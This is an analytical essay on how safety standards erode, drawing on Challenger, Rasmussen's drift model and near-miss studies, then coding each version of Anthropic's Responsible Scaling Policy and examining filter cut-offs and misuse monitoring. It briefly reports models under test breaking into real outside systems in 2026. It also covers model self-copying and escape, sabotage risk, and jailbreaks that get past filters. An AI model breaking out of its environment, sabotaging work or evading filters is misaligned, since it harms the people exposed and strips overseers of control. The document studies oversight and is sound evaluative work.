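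The publisher's summary of Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* calls the launch a disastrous mistake, not misconduct, but Vice's *How mistakes were made* puts more weight on what managers knew. It cites the presidential commission's finding that NASA managers had known since 1977 that the O-rings performed poorly in the cold. Engineers also warned about low temperatures before the launch. Vaughan, too, says that everyone at NASA knew about the problem, and that the question is how they judged the risk. Still, the two accounts suggest different remedies. Better evidence may correct a mistaken judgment, but an engineer whose warning meets resistance also needs the authority to stop a launch.

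### Work that moves towards the boundary

Vaughan explains how one agency came to accept two kinds of damage. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a more general mechanism. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety in Denmark, pictured work as movement in a space with three boundaries. The organization fails economically if work crosses the first boundary, and the workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it may cause an accident.

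Inside this space, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, and both pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while the campaigns are running.

In a system with several layers of defense, a failure in one layer often has no visible effect, so workers may not notice that they have crossed the boundary. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten. Together they miss 1 in 1,000, and the company has a 95% chance of getting through 50 serious attacks unharmed. If one safeguard stops working, the other two together miss 1 in 100. The risk per attack is ten times higher, but the company still has a 61% chance of getting through all 50 unharmed. Rasmussen therefore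 expects such defenses to degrade over time when pressure to cut costs dominates.

His main example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced its stability, while time pressure and a change of docking procedure affected how the crew worked. People in different departments and companies made these decisions, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. The same can happen in an AI company when separate teams change its models, filters and customer exemptions.

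Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. This is harder with AI, since nobody knows exactly where the boundary of catastrophic misuse lies.

A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift Rasmussen described. This shows that his mechanism is coherent, but not that real organizations follow it.

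### Near misses that count as successes

A near miss is an event that could have ended in failure but did not, partly by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

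In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Those with information about an earlier near miss were more likely to choose the riskier one. They felt that the danger was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had reasonably concluded from the near miss that the system was sturdier than expected, but their analysis suggests that the change was mostly in how the danger felt.

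The effect extends to risk experts. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarizes a later study by the same researchers and Matthew Cronin, in which experts and members of the public decided how much flood insurance to buy. Those who had escaped flood damage by luck bought less than those without that experience, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

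The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect on risk-taking. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Readers of a company report may therefore respond differently to "the second filter stopped the attack" than to "the first filter failed and only one was left".

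Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the extra risk-taking after near misses to people neglecting the base rate, which is how often such situations end badly. They neglect it more when they think in concrete terms, because they give more weight to the details of the particular case. A discussion of an incident should therefore start with the base rate.

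Other results are less clear, and near misses evidently do not always make people complacent. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports an experiment in which near-losses changed how much insurance people supplied and demanded when they were uncertain what others would do, but had no effect on how individuals valued it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of evacuation in the Carolinas in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect but found none.

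If managers record near misses as successes, any rule that adjusts a standard to recent results, such as the moving average, will use the wrong data.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Accident investigators look for warnings after they know the outcome, and they almost always find some, because every complex organization has anomalies it has accepted. To know whether accepted anomalies predict disaster, investigators would also have to count them in organizations that had no disaster. If 90% of failed projects and 90% of successful ones had accepted anomalies, finding them would not help an evaluator predict failure.

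This objection applies strongly to Rasmussen, who relied on the court reports from the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. It also applies to Vaughan, who acknowledges part of it. She warns that hindsight draws attention to the changes at NASA that failed and away from the mistakes that other changes prevented. Columbia is not an independent confirmation of her account of Challenger, because she worked on the staff of the board that investigated it, and the board deliberately compared the two accidents.

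Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. Roger Pielke had studied the shuttle program for a master's thesis, and in September 2002, five months before the loss of Columbia, he wrote that NASA was nearly certain to lose another shuttle. Pielke (2024) explains in *Lost in Space* that he used only the flight history and the binomial distribution, the same arithmetic as in the example of 50 releases. At one loss per 100 flights, the chance of another is 63% over the next 100 flights and 95% over the next 300. He did not need to find the faulty part to make the forecast, so NASA could not use it to decide what to fix.

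*A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane Normal Operations* covers pilots who fly by sight and run into cloud or bad weather. Pilots who perceived less risk had been through more bad weather and were more likely to enter it deliberately. This fits normalization, but pilots who were already bold may also meet more bad weather.

Comparing similar products also helps. Engineers Ireland reports that acceleration problems rose from under 10% of complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009, the year of a fatal crash in another Toyota-built car. For the Honda Accord, the share typically stayed below 10% over the same period. An analyst could have seen the difference before the crash, although publicity can also increase complaints.

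The near-miss experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers chose the outcomes themselves, but they cannot show that organizations drift into disaster. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that people often relax after harmless anomalies, especially under pressure, but does not establish how often this ends in an accident. That tendency is enough to justify investigating how a clean record came about.

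### A procedure for reading a clean record

Chaikin, in *The Next Accident*, recalls a NASA safety official telling engineers that the stretch since Columbia was the longest US human spaceflight had gone without a major accident, and that every passing day set a new record. The official presented the record as something they had to keep earning. An evaluator can view an AI company's record the same way when the company loosened a required safeguard two years ago and reports 60 releases since then without a serious accident.

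1. Count the exposures. Twelve of the 60 releases came out in the past three months, too recently for slow harms to appear. Another eight lacked the dangerous ability that the safeguard addresses. That leaves 40 relevant releases.

2. List the near misses, using a definition set in advance. In US nuclear power, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* explains, the term covers events that raise the risk of core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team. An AI company could include any failure of a required safeguard in use, and any case like those of summer 2026, when models under test broke into real outside systems. For each one, ask whether a working safeguard or luck prevented the harm. Suppose the company finds four in 40 releases, and its experts judge that one in 20 such events would end in a serious accident. The estimated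 risk is then 1 in 200 per release. The one-in-20 figure is a judgment, but others can examine and dispute it.

3. Ask what the company would have detected. Staff often miss near misses or leave them unreported. Of the 349 nurses surveyed in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% correctly recognized a near miss, and 50.7% said they rarely or never reported them. Leadership can change this. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen, a business professor, who found that NASA recognized more near misses when it emphasized safety. A rise in reports may therefore mean better reporting, not more danger. Accidents can also go undetected, for example if nobody traces a cyberattack back to the model that helped with it.

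4. State the bound. If the company would learn of a fraction d of serious accidents, the upper limit is about 3/(n × d). With 40 releases and a detection rate of one half, it is 3/20, or 15%.

The company can then report no known serious accident in 40 relevant releases, four near misses, and an upper limit of 15% on the risk per release. It would need 1,200 relevant releases, at the same rate of detection, to show from the record alone that the risk is below 1 in 200.

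## Comparing successive versions of a safety policy

Anyone can check whether a company has weakened its safety rules by comparing successive versions of them, whereas its accident record provides little evidence of such changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is well suited to this comparison because it was the first safety policy of its kind, Anthropic keeps the old versions online, and nine versions took effect between September 2023 and July 2026.

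### How to record the changes

Version 1.0 is the fixed baseline. For every version, an evaluator records six things:

1. the capability thresholds
2. the tests for them, including how often the company runs them
3. the required safeguards
4. the company's response if a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are missing
5. the exceptions
6. who may decide that a model has crossed a threshold, approve a release or change the policy

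Each change from the previous version is then marked *tighter* if it increases protection or *looser* if it reduces it. A change is marked *moved* if the company replaced a requirement with one of a different kind, which may protect more in some cases and less in others. It is marked *unclear* if the wording doesn't show whether protection increased or decreased. Clarifications that leave everyone's duties the same are not marked.

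The marks describe only what the company may now do. Its reasons belong in a separate column, along with the date and any relevant events at the time.

The evaluator also compares each version directly with the baseline. If a company adds a threshold in one version and removes it in the next, the step-by-step comparison shows one tightening and one loosening. Comparing the later version with the baseline correctly shows no change.

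A redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion, makes comparing two versions much faster. Anthropic links to redlines of its safety policy for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites. The changelog at the back of the policy doesn't list the changes in 3.0 and only links to the announcement. The evaluator therefore has to compare the full texts of 2.0 and 3.0 with those of the versions before them.

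### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

In version 1.0, Anthropic matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI's summary, the central promise was that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe.

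Version 2.0, released in October 2024, changed all six items. The clearest change was to the interval between evaluations, which went from three months to six. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. It said the three-month interval had made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

This change loosens the policy. If Anthropic tests exactly on schedule, the average age of its latest results doubles from about six weeks to three months. The extra time may well produce better tests, but that is a prediction, whereas the policy explicitly allows three more months between tests. The effect is limited for fast-growing models because Anthropic also had to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods.

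Simon's principle predicts that a requirement will be relaxed after it is missed, although missing one by three days is a small failure. The same review found other shortfalls, which Anthropic handled differently. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold safety margin, and it dropped the margin. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, and the company began to track these gaps. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

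Four other changes in version 2.0 were looser, according to the changelog and GovAI:

- Signs of self-copying no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.
- The ASL-2 security standard no longer had to protect against large-scale attacks or against distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs.
- For internal use and for sufficiently trusted outside users, access controls and monitoring replaced intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses.
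- The emergency exception became a broader competitor clause. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Version 2.0 also tightened the policy in three ways. Anthropic added a capability threshold for systems that can significantly advance AI development, introduced written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought more internal criticism and outside expertise into its decisions.

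Two changes count as "moved." Anthropic now had to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. It also replaced lists of specific safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards must achieve. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. That is plausible, but outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

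An evaluator who relied on the changelog would have missed at least one change. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that version 1.0 dealt with "containment", which covered both a model escaping from the company's systems and people stealing it, while version 2.0 dealt only with security. The post concedes that the containment rules did not really cover escape at ASL-3, so the practical loss is unclear.

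Version 2.1, in March 2025, mostly changed thresholds. Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, which made the policy tighter. It split the AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It also replaced a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The split and the new promise both count as moved.

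Version 2.2, released in May 2025, changed only a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a highly capable government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous use by large numbers of people was more likely to result from bypassing the filters than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

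Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the revised standard is looser. Anthropic narrowed it in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, at about the time it first had to meet the standard. This timing does not refute the company's reasoning, but evaluators should know about it when judging that reasoning.

### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. The largest change was to what Anthropic says it will do when safeguards are missing. Version 2.2 opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI reads this as implying that Anthropic would pause if it thought the risk unacceptable, and notes that version 3.0 removed the language. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a company that pauses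 alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, or if all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. In other situations it may pause but has not promised to. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

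Version 3.0 also replaced the two AI research thresholds with one, set at roughly the higher of the old levels. A model now crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The change removed the entry-level researcher threshold and the duty attached to it, which was to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

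Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the entry-level threshold. But it had written that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. This means the company removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. Anthropic did not use the ambiguity to avoid assessing the risk, though. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold.

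RAND, a research organization, has defined a scale of security levels for AI companies, on which Level 4 would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. In Anthropic's old policy, Level 4 corresponded to the ASL-4 security standard. In version 3.0, it appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also cited RAND's view that the next level up, Level 5, is "currently not possible".

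Version 3.0 also makes two smaller removals. The old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one covers only the next level. Version 3.0 also drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, which had been under assessment but were never a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for these deletions in the new policy and suggests that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to result in catastrophe.

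### What version 3.0 added

In exchange, Anthropic took on several new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and its reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally. They must list noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, so an evaluator can check for changes in practice that don't appear in the policy text.

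The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk.

The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems to the risks the policy covers. It also added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more.

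These additions have had some effect. One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its rewards program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the rewards programs it ran between April and September 2026, and, by its own assessment, met the goal on October 6, almost three months early.

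The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of the Risk Reports but came to see it after finding, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August 2026 report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

Outside review has also started, but it is seriously limited because the public can't check much of the evidence behind it. METR examined Anthropic's AI research with access to private data and could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

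### GovAI's assessment

The most careful outside comparison of versions 2.2 and 3.0 is GovAI's analysis, in which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give their own views rather than the organization's. They concluded that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard but had weakened its commitment to adopt stronger ones.

GovAI describes the underlying change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future protection and could lower it if competitors did less. Under the new one, it starts with a lower level and adds protection if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

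Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking the commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and publishing a Risk Report that admits the risk is too high but still defends the release will not have the same effect.

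They became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the competitor clause had always made the commitment conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards. They preferred that Anthropic openly drop the promise rather than pause, or keep the promise but invoke the exception.

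They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. They also objected that the new transparency depends mostly on self-reporting, since the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

GovAI's distinction between existing and future safeguards is accurate, but it goes out of date quickly because a future safeguard becomes a current one when a model reaches the threshold for it. GovAI last updated the analysis in March 2026. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the AI research threshold, so some commitments that were still in the future in March now apply.

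### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The four later revisions are much smaller, but two of them changed the AI research threshold again. In version 3.1, on April 2, 2026, Anthropic specified that "double the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, so the threshold is harder to reach under the specified meaning. The change therefore loosened the policy for readers who had taken version 3.0 to mean productivity, but not for those who had understood it as Anthropic did.

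Anthropic's web page describes the update as a clarification that does not significantly change the policy. The changelog mostly agrees but adds that the new definition involves "some substantive changes". The same version revised how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports and stated that Anthropic may consider pausing in situations the policy does not cover. That statement gets no mark because the company was always free to consider pausing.

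Version 3.2, on April 29, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, along with a new right to regular briefings. All three changes tighten the policy. They also partly address GovAI's complaint that outside review was compulsory only in narrow circumstances, because the trust can now request a review at any time.

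Version 3.3, on May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the changelog. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a weapon would require. The weapon must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19. An evaluator needs the redline to see which of these conditions are new, and even then may find that some models would cross the revised threshold sooner than the old one and others later. The version also refined the rules on when Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model between Risk Reports. The changelog alone does not show whether either change made the policy stricter or looser.

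Version 3.4, on July 8, made five changes:

| Change in version 3.4 | Mark |
|---|---|
| The AI research threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays flat or slows | Looser |
| At least 200 employees must see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| A Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Moved |
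| Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tighter |
| Different outside reviewers may each examine a different part of a report | Moved |

Anthropic had reasons for each change. For example, it expected the 30-day gap to make reports more thorough, and wanted to restrict some highly sensitive information as its staff grew. The rule on redactions made little practical difference because the previous Risk Report had already met it.

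Anthropic updated the policy's web page on December 2, 2026 without introducing a new version, so the running comparison ends in July.

Important decisions have also appeared outside the policy. Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold in a filing for its stock market listing, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement on the policy page. Zinner compared the filings in the same way. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it removed the sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

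A company's practice can also become stricter while the text of its policy stays the same. Anthropic's November pause in general releases is one of several voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Until it does, an evaluator should record these steps separately from the policy, because the company can reverse them without issuing a new version.

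### Adding up the marks

The table gives the number of marks for each version. The running total is the number of tighter changes so far minus the number of looser ones.

| Version | Tighter | Looser | Moved | Unclear | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
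| 3.1 (April 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |

The six tighter changes in version 3.0 are the Risk Reports, the Roadmap, outside review, the sabotage category, approval by the board and trust, and the promise to match better safeguards. The five looser changes remove the pause commitment, the entry-level research threshold, the promise of Level 4 security, the safeguards for later levels, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Splitting chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel ones counts as moved, and deleting cyberattacks counts as unclear.

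This count gives the removal of the pause commitment the same weight as the trust's right to briefings, although the pause commitment determined whether Anthropic could release a dangerous model at all. The count shows Anthropic's policy becoming slightly tighter since 2023, but almost nobody who has read both versions would accept that summary.

The total also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the changes. Counting the trust's three new rights as one change would lower the total from +1 to −1. A company that wanted to look good could remove one central promise, add a dozen small reporting duties, and still raise its total.

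Comparing version 3.4 directly with the baseline is more informative:

| Item | Version 1.0 | Version 3.4 | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | One for self-copying, none for AI research | One for AI research, none for self-copying alone | Moved |
| Tests | Specified in advance, every three months | Evidence and argument in a report every three to six months | Moved |
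| Required safeguards | Stronger levels required as models improve | ASL-3 protections promised, most stronger ones only recommended to the industry | Looser for future models |
| Response if safeguards are missing | Pause | Delay promised in two situations that depend on competitors | Looser |
| Exceptions | Extreme emergency | Few needed, since most stronger safeguards are no longer unconditional | Looser |
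| Who decides | Company leaders, with fewer outside checks | Company leaders, with the trust able to request outside review | Tighter |

Anthropic has strengthened its rules on how it makes and reports decisions but weakened its rules on what it must do when safeguards are missing.

The definition of catastrophic risk also changed, though the changelog doesn't itemize this. In version 1.0, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. In version 3.4, the examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. An accident that killed 5,000 people clearly met the old definition and may not meet the new one. The individual thresholds have their own descriptions of harm, which makes the effect of the change hard to judge, so the count excludes it.

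### Where coders would disagree

Two careful people would not produce the same table, and the most important example is the pause commitment. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the new version by arguing that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the company had never firmly bound itself, and version 3.0 mainly corrected a false impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi takes the opposite view, that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions.

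The disagreement is about whether to code the legal effect of the text, including its footnotes, or what readers reasonably understood it to mean. The change is small by the first measure and very large by the second. GovAI accepts parts of both views. It thinks the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding. The safest course is to code the text, mark the change as a loosening (which it is on either reading), and record in a separate note how people had understood the text.

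Clarifications cause a similar problem. Anthropic maintains that its July change to the AI research threshold reflects what it had always meant, which was the start of rapid self-improvement by AI. A coder who accepts this would not mark the change. But a clarification that makes a threshold harder to cross has the same effect as loosening it, at least for readers who did not know what the company meant. METR later judged it plausible that, when Anthropic made this clarification, the company was about to cross the threshold or had just crossed it.

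Coders can also disagree about exchanges. When Anthropic replaced specified tests with a general argument, one coder might judge that protection fell because outsiders can no longer check a fixed test, while another might judge that it rose because the company must now consider dangers the tests would miss. "Moved" can be the right code for such a change, but coders can also use it to avoid deciding difficult cases. A good rule is to have them write a sentence naming one situation in which the new requirement protects more and one in which it protects less. If they can think of only one of these, the change is tighter or looser.

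It helps to have two people code the changes separately. Suppose they agree on 29 of the 41 marks in the table, or 71%. Some of that agreement is luck. If both use the four marks in the proportions shown above, they would agree on about 28% by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts this from both the actual and the maximum agreement:

κ = (0.71 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.6

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. A result of 0.6 is respectable for judgments of this kind, but it matters more which 12 changes the two coders disagree on. If one of them is the pause commitment, the coders have different accounts of the policy, however well they agree on the rest.

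A more basic objection is that the wording may not matter much. thezvi paid less attention than usual to the exact text of version 3.0 because its fundamental design principle is flexibility. The more a policy leaves to the company's judgment, the less an evaluator can learn from its text, and the more they need to examine the company's decisions. But an evaluator can still detect a move from fixed rules to judgment by comparing the versions.

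### Putting the same model through every version

The best way to judge how much each change matters is to work out what each version of the policy would require for a few hypothetical models. A change that affects none of the results is probably minor, while one that turns "may not release" into "may release" is major, even if it takes up only one sentence.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed its ASL-3 protections in place before releasing a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Under version 3.4, it promises to maintain or improve the same protections. The result is nearly the same, which is consistent with GovAI's assessment.

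For a model that can do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher but has not doubled the pace of progress, protection rose and then fell across versions. Version 1.0 had no threshold for AI research, so the model would have triggered stronger safeguards only for other reasons, such as an ability to copy itself. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. Under version 3.4, the model does not cross the AI research threshold, although Anthropic would still discuss the danger of sabotage in its Risk Reports. A comparison of only the first and last versions would not show the temporary increase.

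Finally, suppose a model doubles the pace of progress and Anthropic's security could not stop a capable state from stealing it. Version 2.2 implied a commitment to hold the model back until the risk was acceptable, unless the competitor clause applied. Under version 3.4, Anthropic may go ahead while it works on ambitious security projects, keeps central records of its AI development and publishes its findings, unless one of the two situations involving competitors obliges it to delay.

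This last model is no longer far-fetched, given what Anthropic declared in November. It also exposes a gap in the current text, which requires outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. Anthropic based its declaration on expected models, not its newest one, so it is unclear whether the declaration alone makes a review compulsory. However, the company's plans for this threshold include a review, and the trust can request one in any case.

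## Setting and monitoring refusal limits in a product

A product team can move a filter's cut-off without changing the written policy, so comparing policies reveals little about refusal limits. After such a change, the team learns about its effects mostly from users, who notice when the filter blocks a harmless request but not when it allows a harmful one.

### What a cut-off trades

A filter blocks conversations that score above a cut-off. No cut-off separates harmful conversations from harmless ones perfectly, because a nurse and a poisoner can ask about the same overdose in the same words. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful conversations but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives.

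Suppose a product handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its managers are choosing between two cut-offs:

| Per day | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 95 | 85 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 50,000 (0.5%) | 10,000 (0.1%) |
| Harmful share of all blocks | 1 in 527 | 1 in 119 |

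Even with the looser cut-off, about 99% of blocks are mistakes, because harmful conversations are so rare.

Loosening the cut-off spares 40,000 harmless conversations a day from refusal and lets 10 more harmful ones through. Managers could describe the increase in harmful conversations as a drop in the catch rate from 95% to 85%, or as three times as many missed conversations. The tripling better reflects the danger, since the missed conversations are the ones that can do harm.

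Loosening the cut-off is worthwhile if a missed harmful conversation does, on average, less than 4,000 times as much damage as an unnecessary block. Suppose one miss in a million leads to a disaster costing $10 billion. The looser cut-off adds 3,650 misses a year, with an expected cost of $36.5 million, and spares 14.6 million harmless conversations. It is then worthwhile if an unnecessary block costs a user more than $2.50. If one miss in 100,000 leads to disaster, the block must cost more than $25. Nobody knows these odds to within a factor of ten, so the calculation cannot settle whether to loosen the cut-off, but it does show that the managers' decision relies on an assumption about them.

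A company can also improve the filter itself. A better filter might catch 95 harmful conversations and block only 10,000 harmless ones. Users would see fewer blocks, just as they would with a looser cut-off, so they couldn't tell from their experience which change the company had made.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets its refusal limit for cybersecurity. Its filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which could serve attack or defense. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a filter), because many jailbreaks work only slightly and unblock requests in the margin without reaching the dangerous ones. As a result, users regularly run into refusals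 that the company itself considers unnecessary in the individual case.

### Why complaints point one way

Users know immediately when a harmless question is blocked and may complain, but someone who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to report it.

Suppose 1% of wrongly blocked users complain, and the company eventually learns of one miss in 50. Under the strict cut-off, it receives 500 complaints a day and hears of a miss every ten days. Under the looser one, it receives 100 complaints a day and hears of a miss about every three days. The managers see 400 fewer complaints a day almost at once, while the extra misses come to light slowly, at about six a month. If they adjust the cut-off to recent results, as in the moving-average model, and complaints make up most of those results, they will keep loosening it.

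Users don't complain about blocking when a filter is switched off. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. The contractors had no reason to notice, since their harmless requests went through as they should.

Users are not reliable judges of danger in their own work either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention to them over time. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness, but it makes a user's approval weak evidence that an action was safe.

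To balance the complaints, a company has to look for misses itself. Reading random conversations is impractical, because under the looser cut-off reviewers would find roughly one miss in every 670,000. A second detector can narrow the search. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

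These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 flags a day in the invented product. Even if those flags included 14 of the 15 misses, only about one flag in 7,000 would be a miss, so reviewers would depend heavily on the priority scores. Still, the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is direct evidence that misses can occur without being reported.

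### The case for loosening

Unnecessary refusals do harm, even if each one does only a little. The people affected by a strict biology filter include patients trying to understand lab results and clinicians looking for help with their work. A filter that blocks everything resembling weapons research will also block some medical research, and even experts find it hard to draw the line between the two. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they are meant to protect against.

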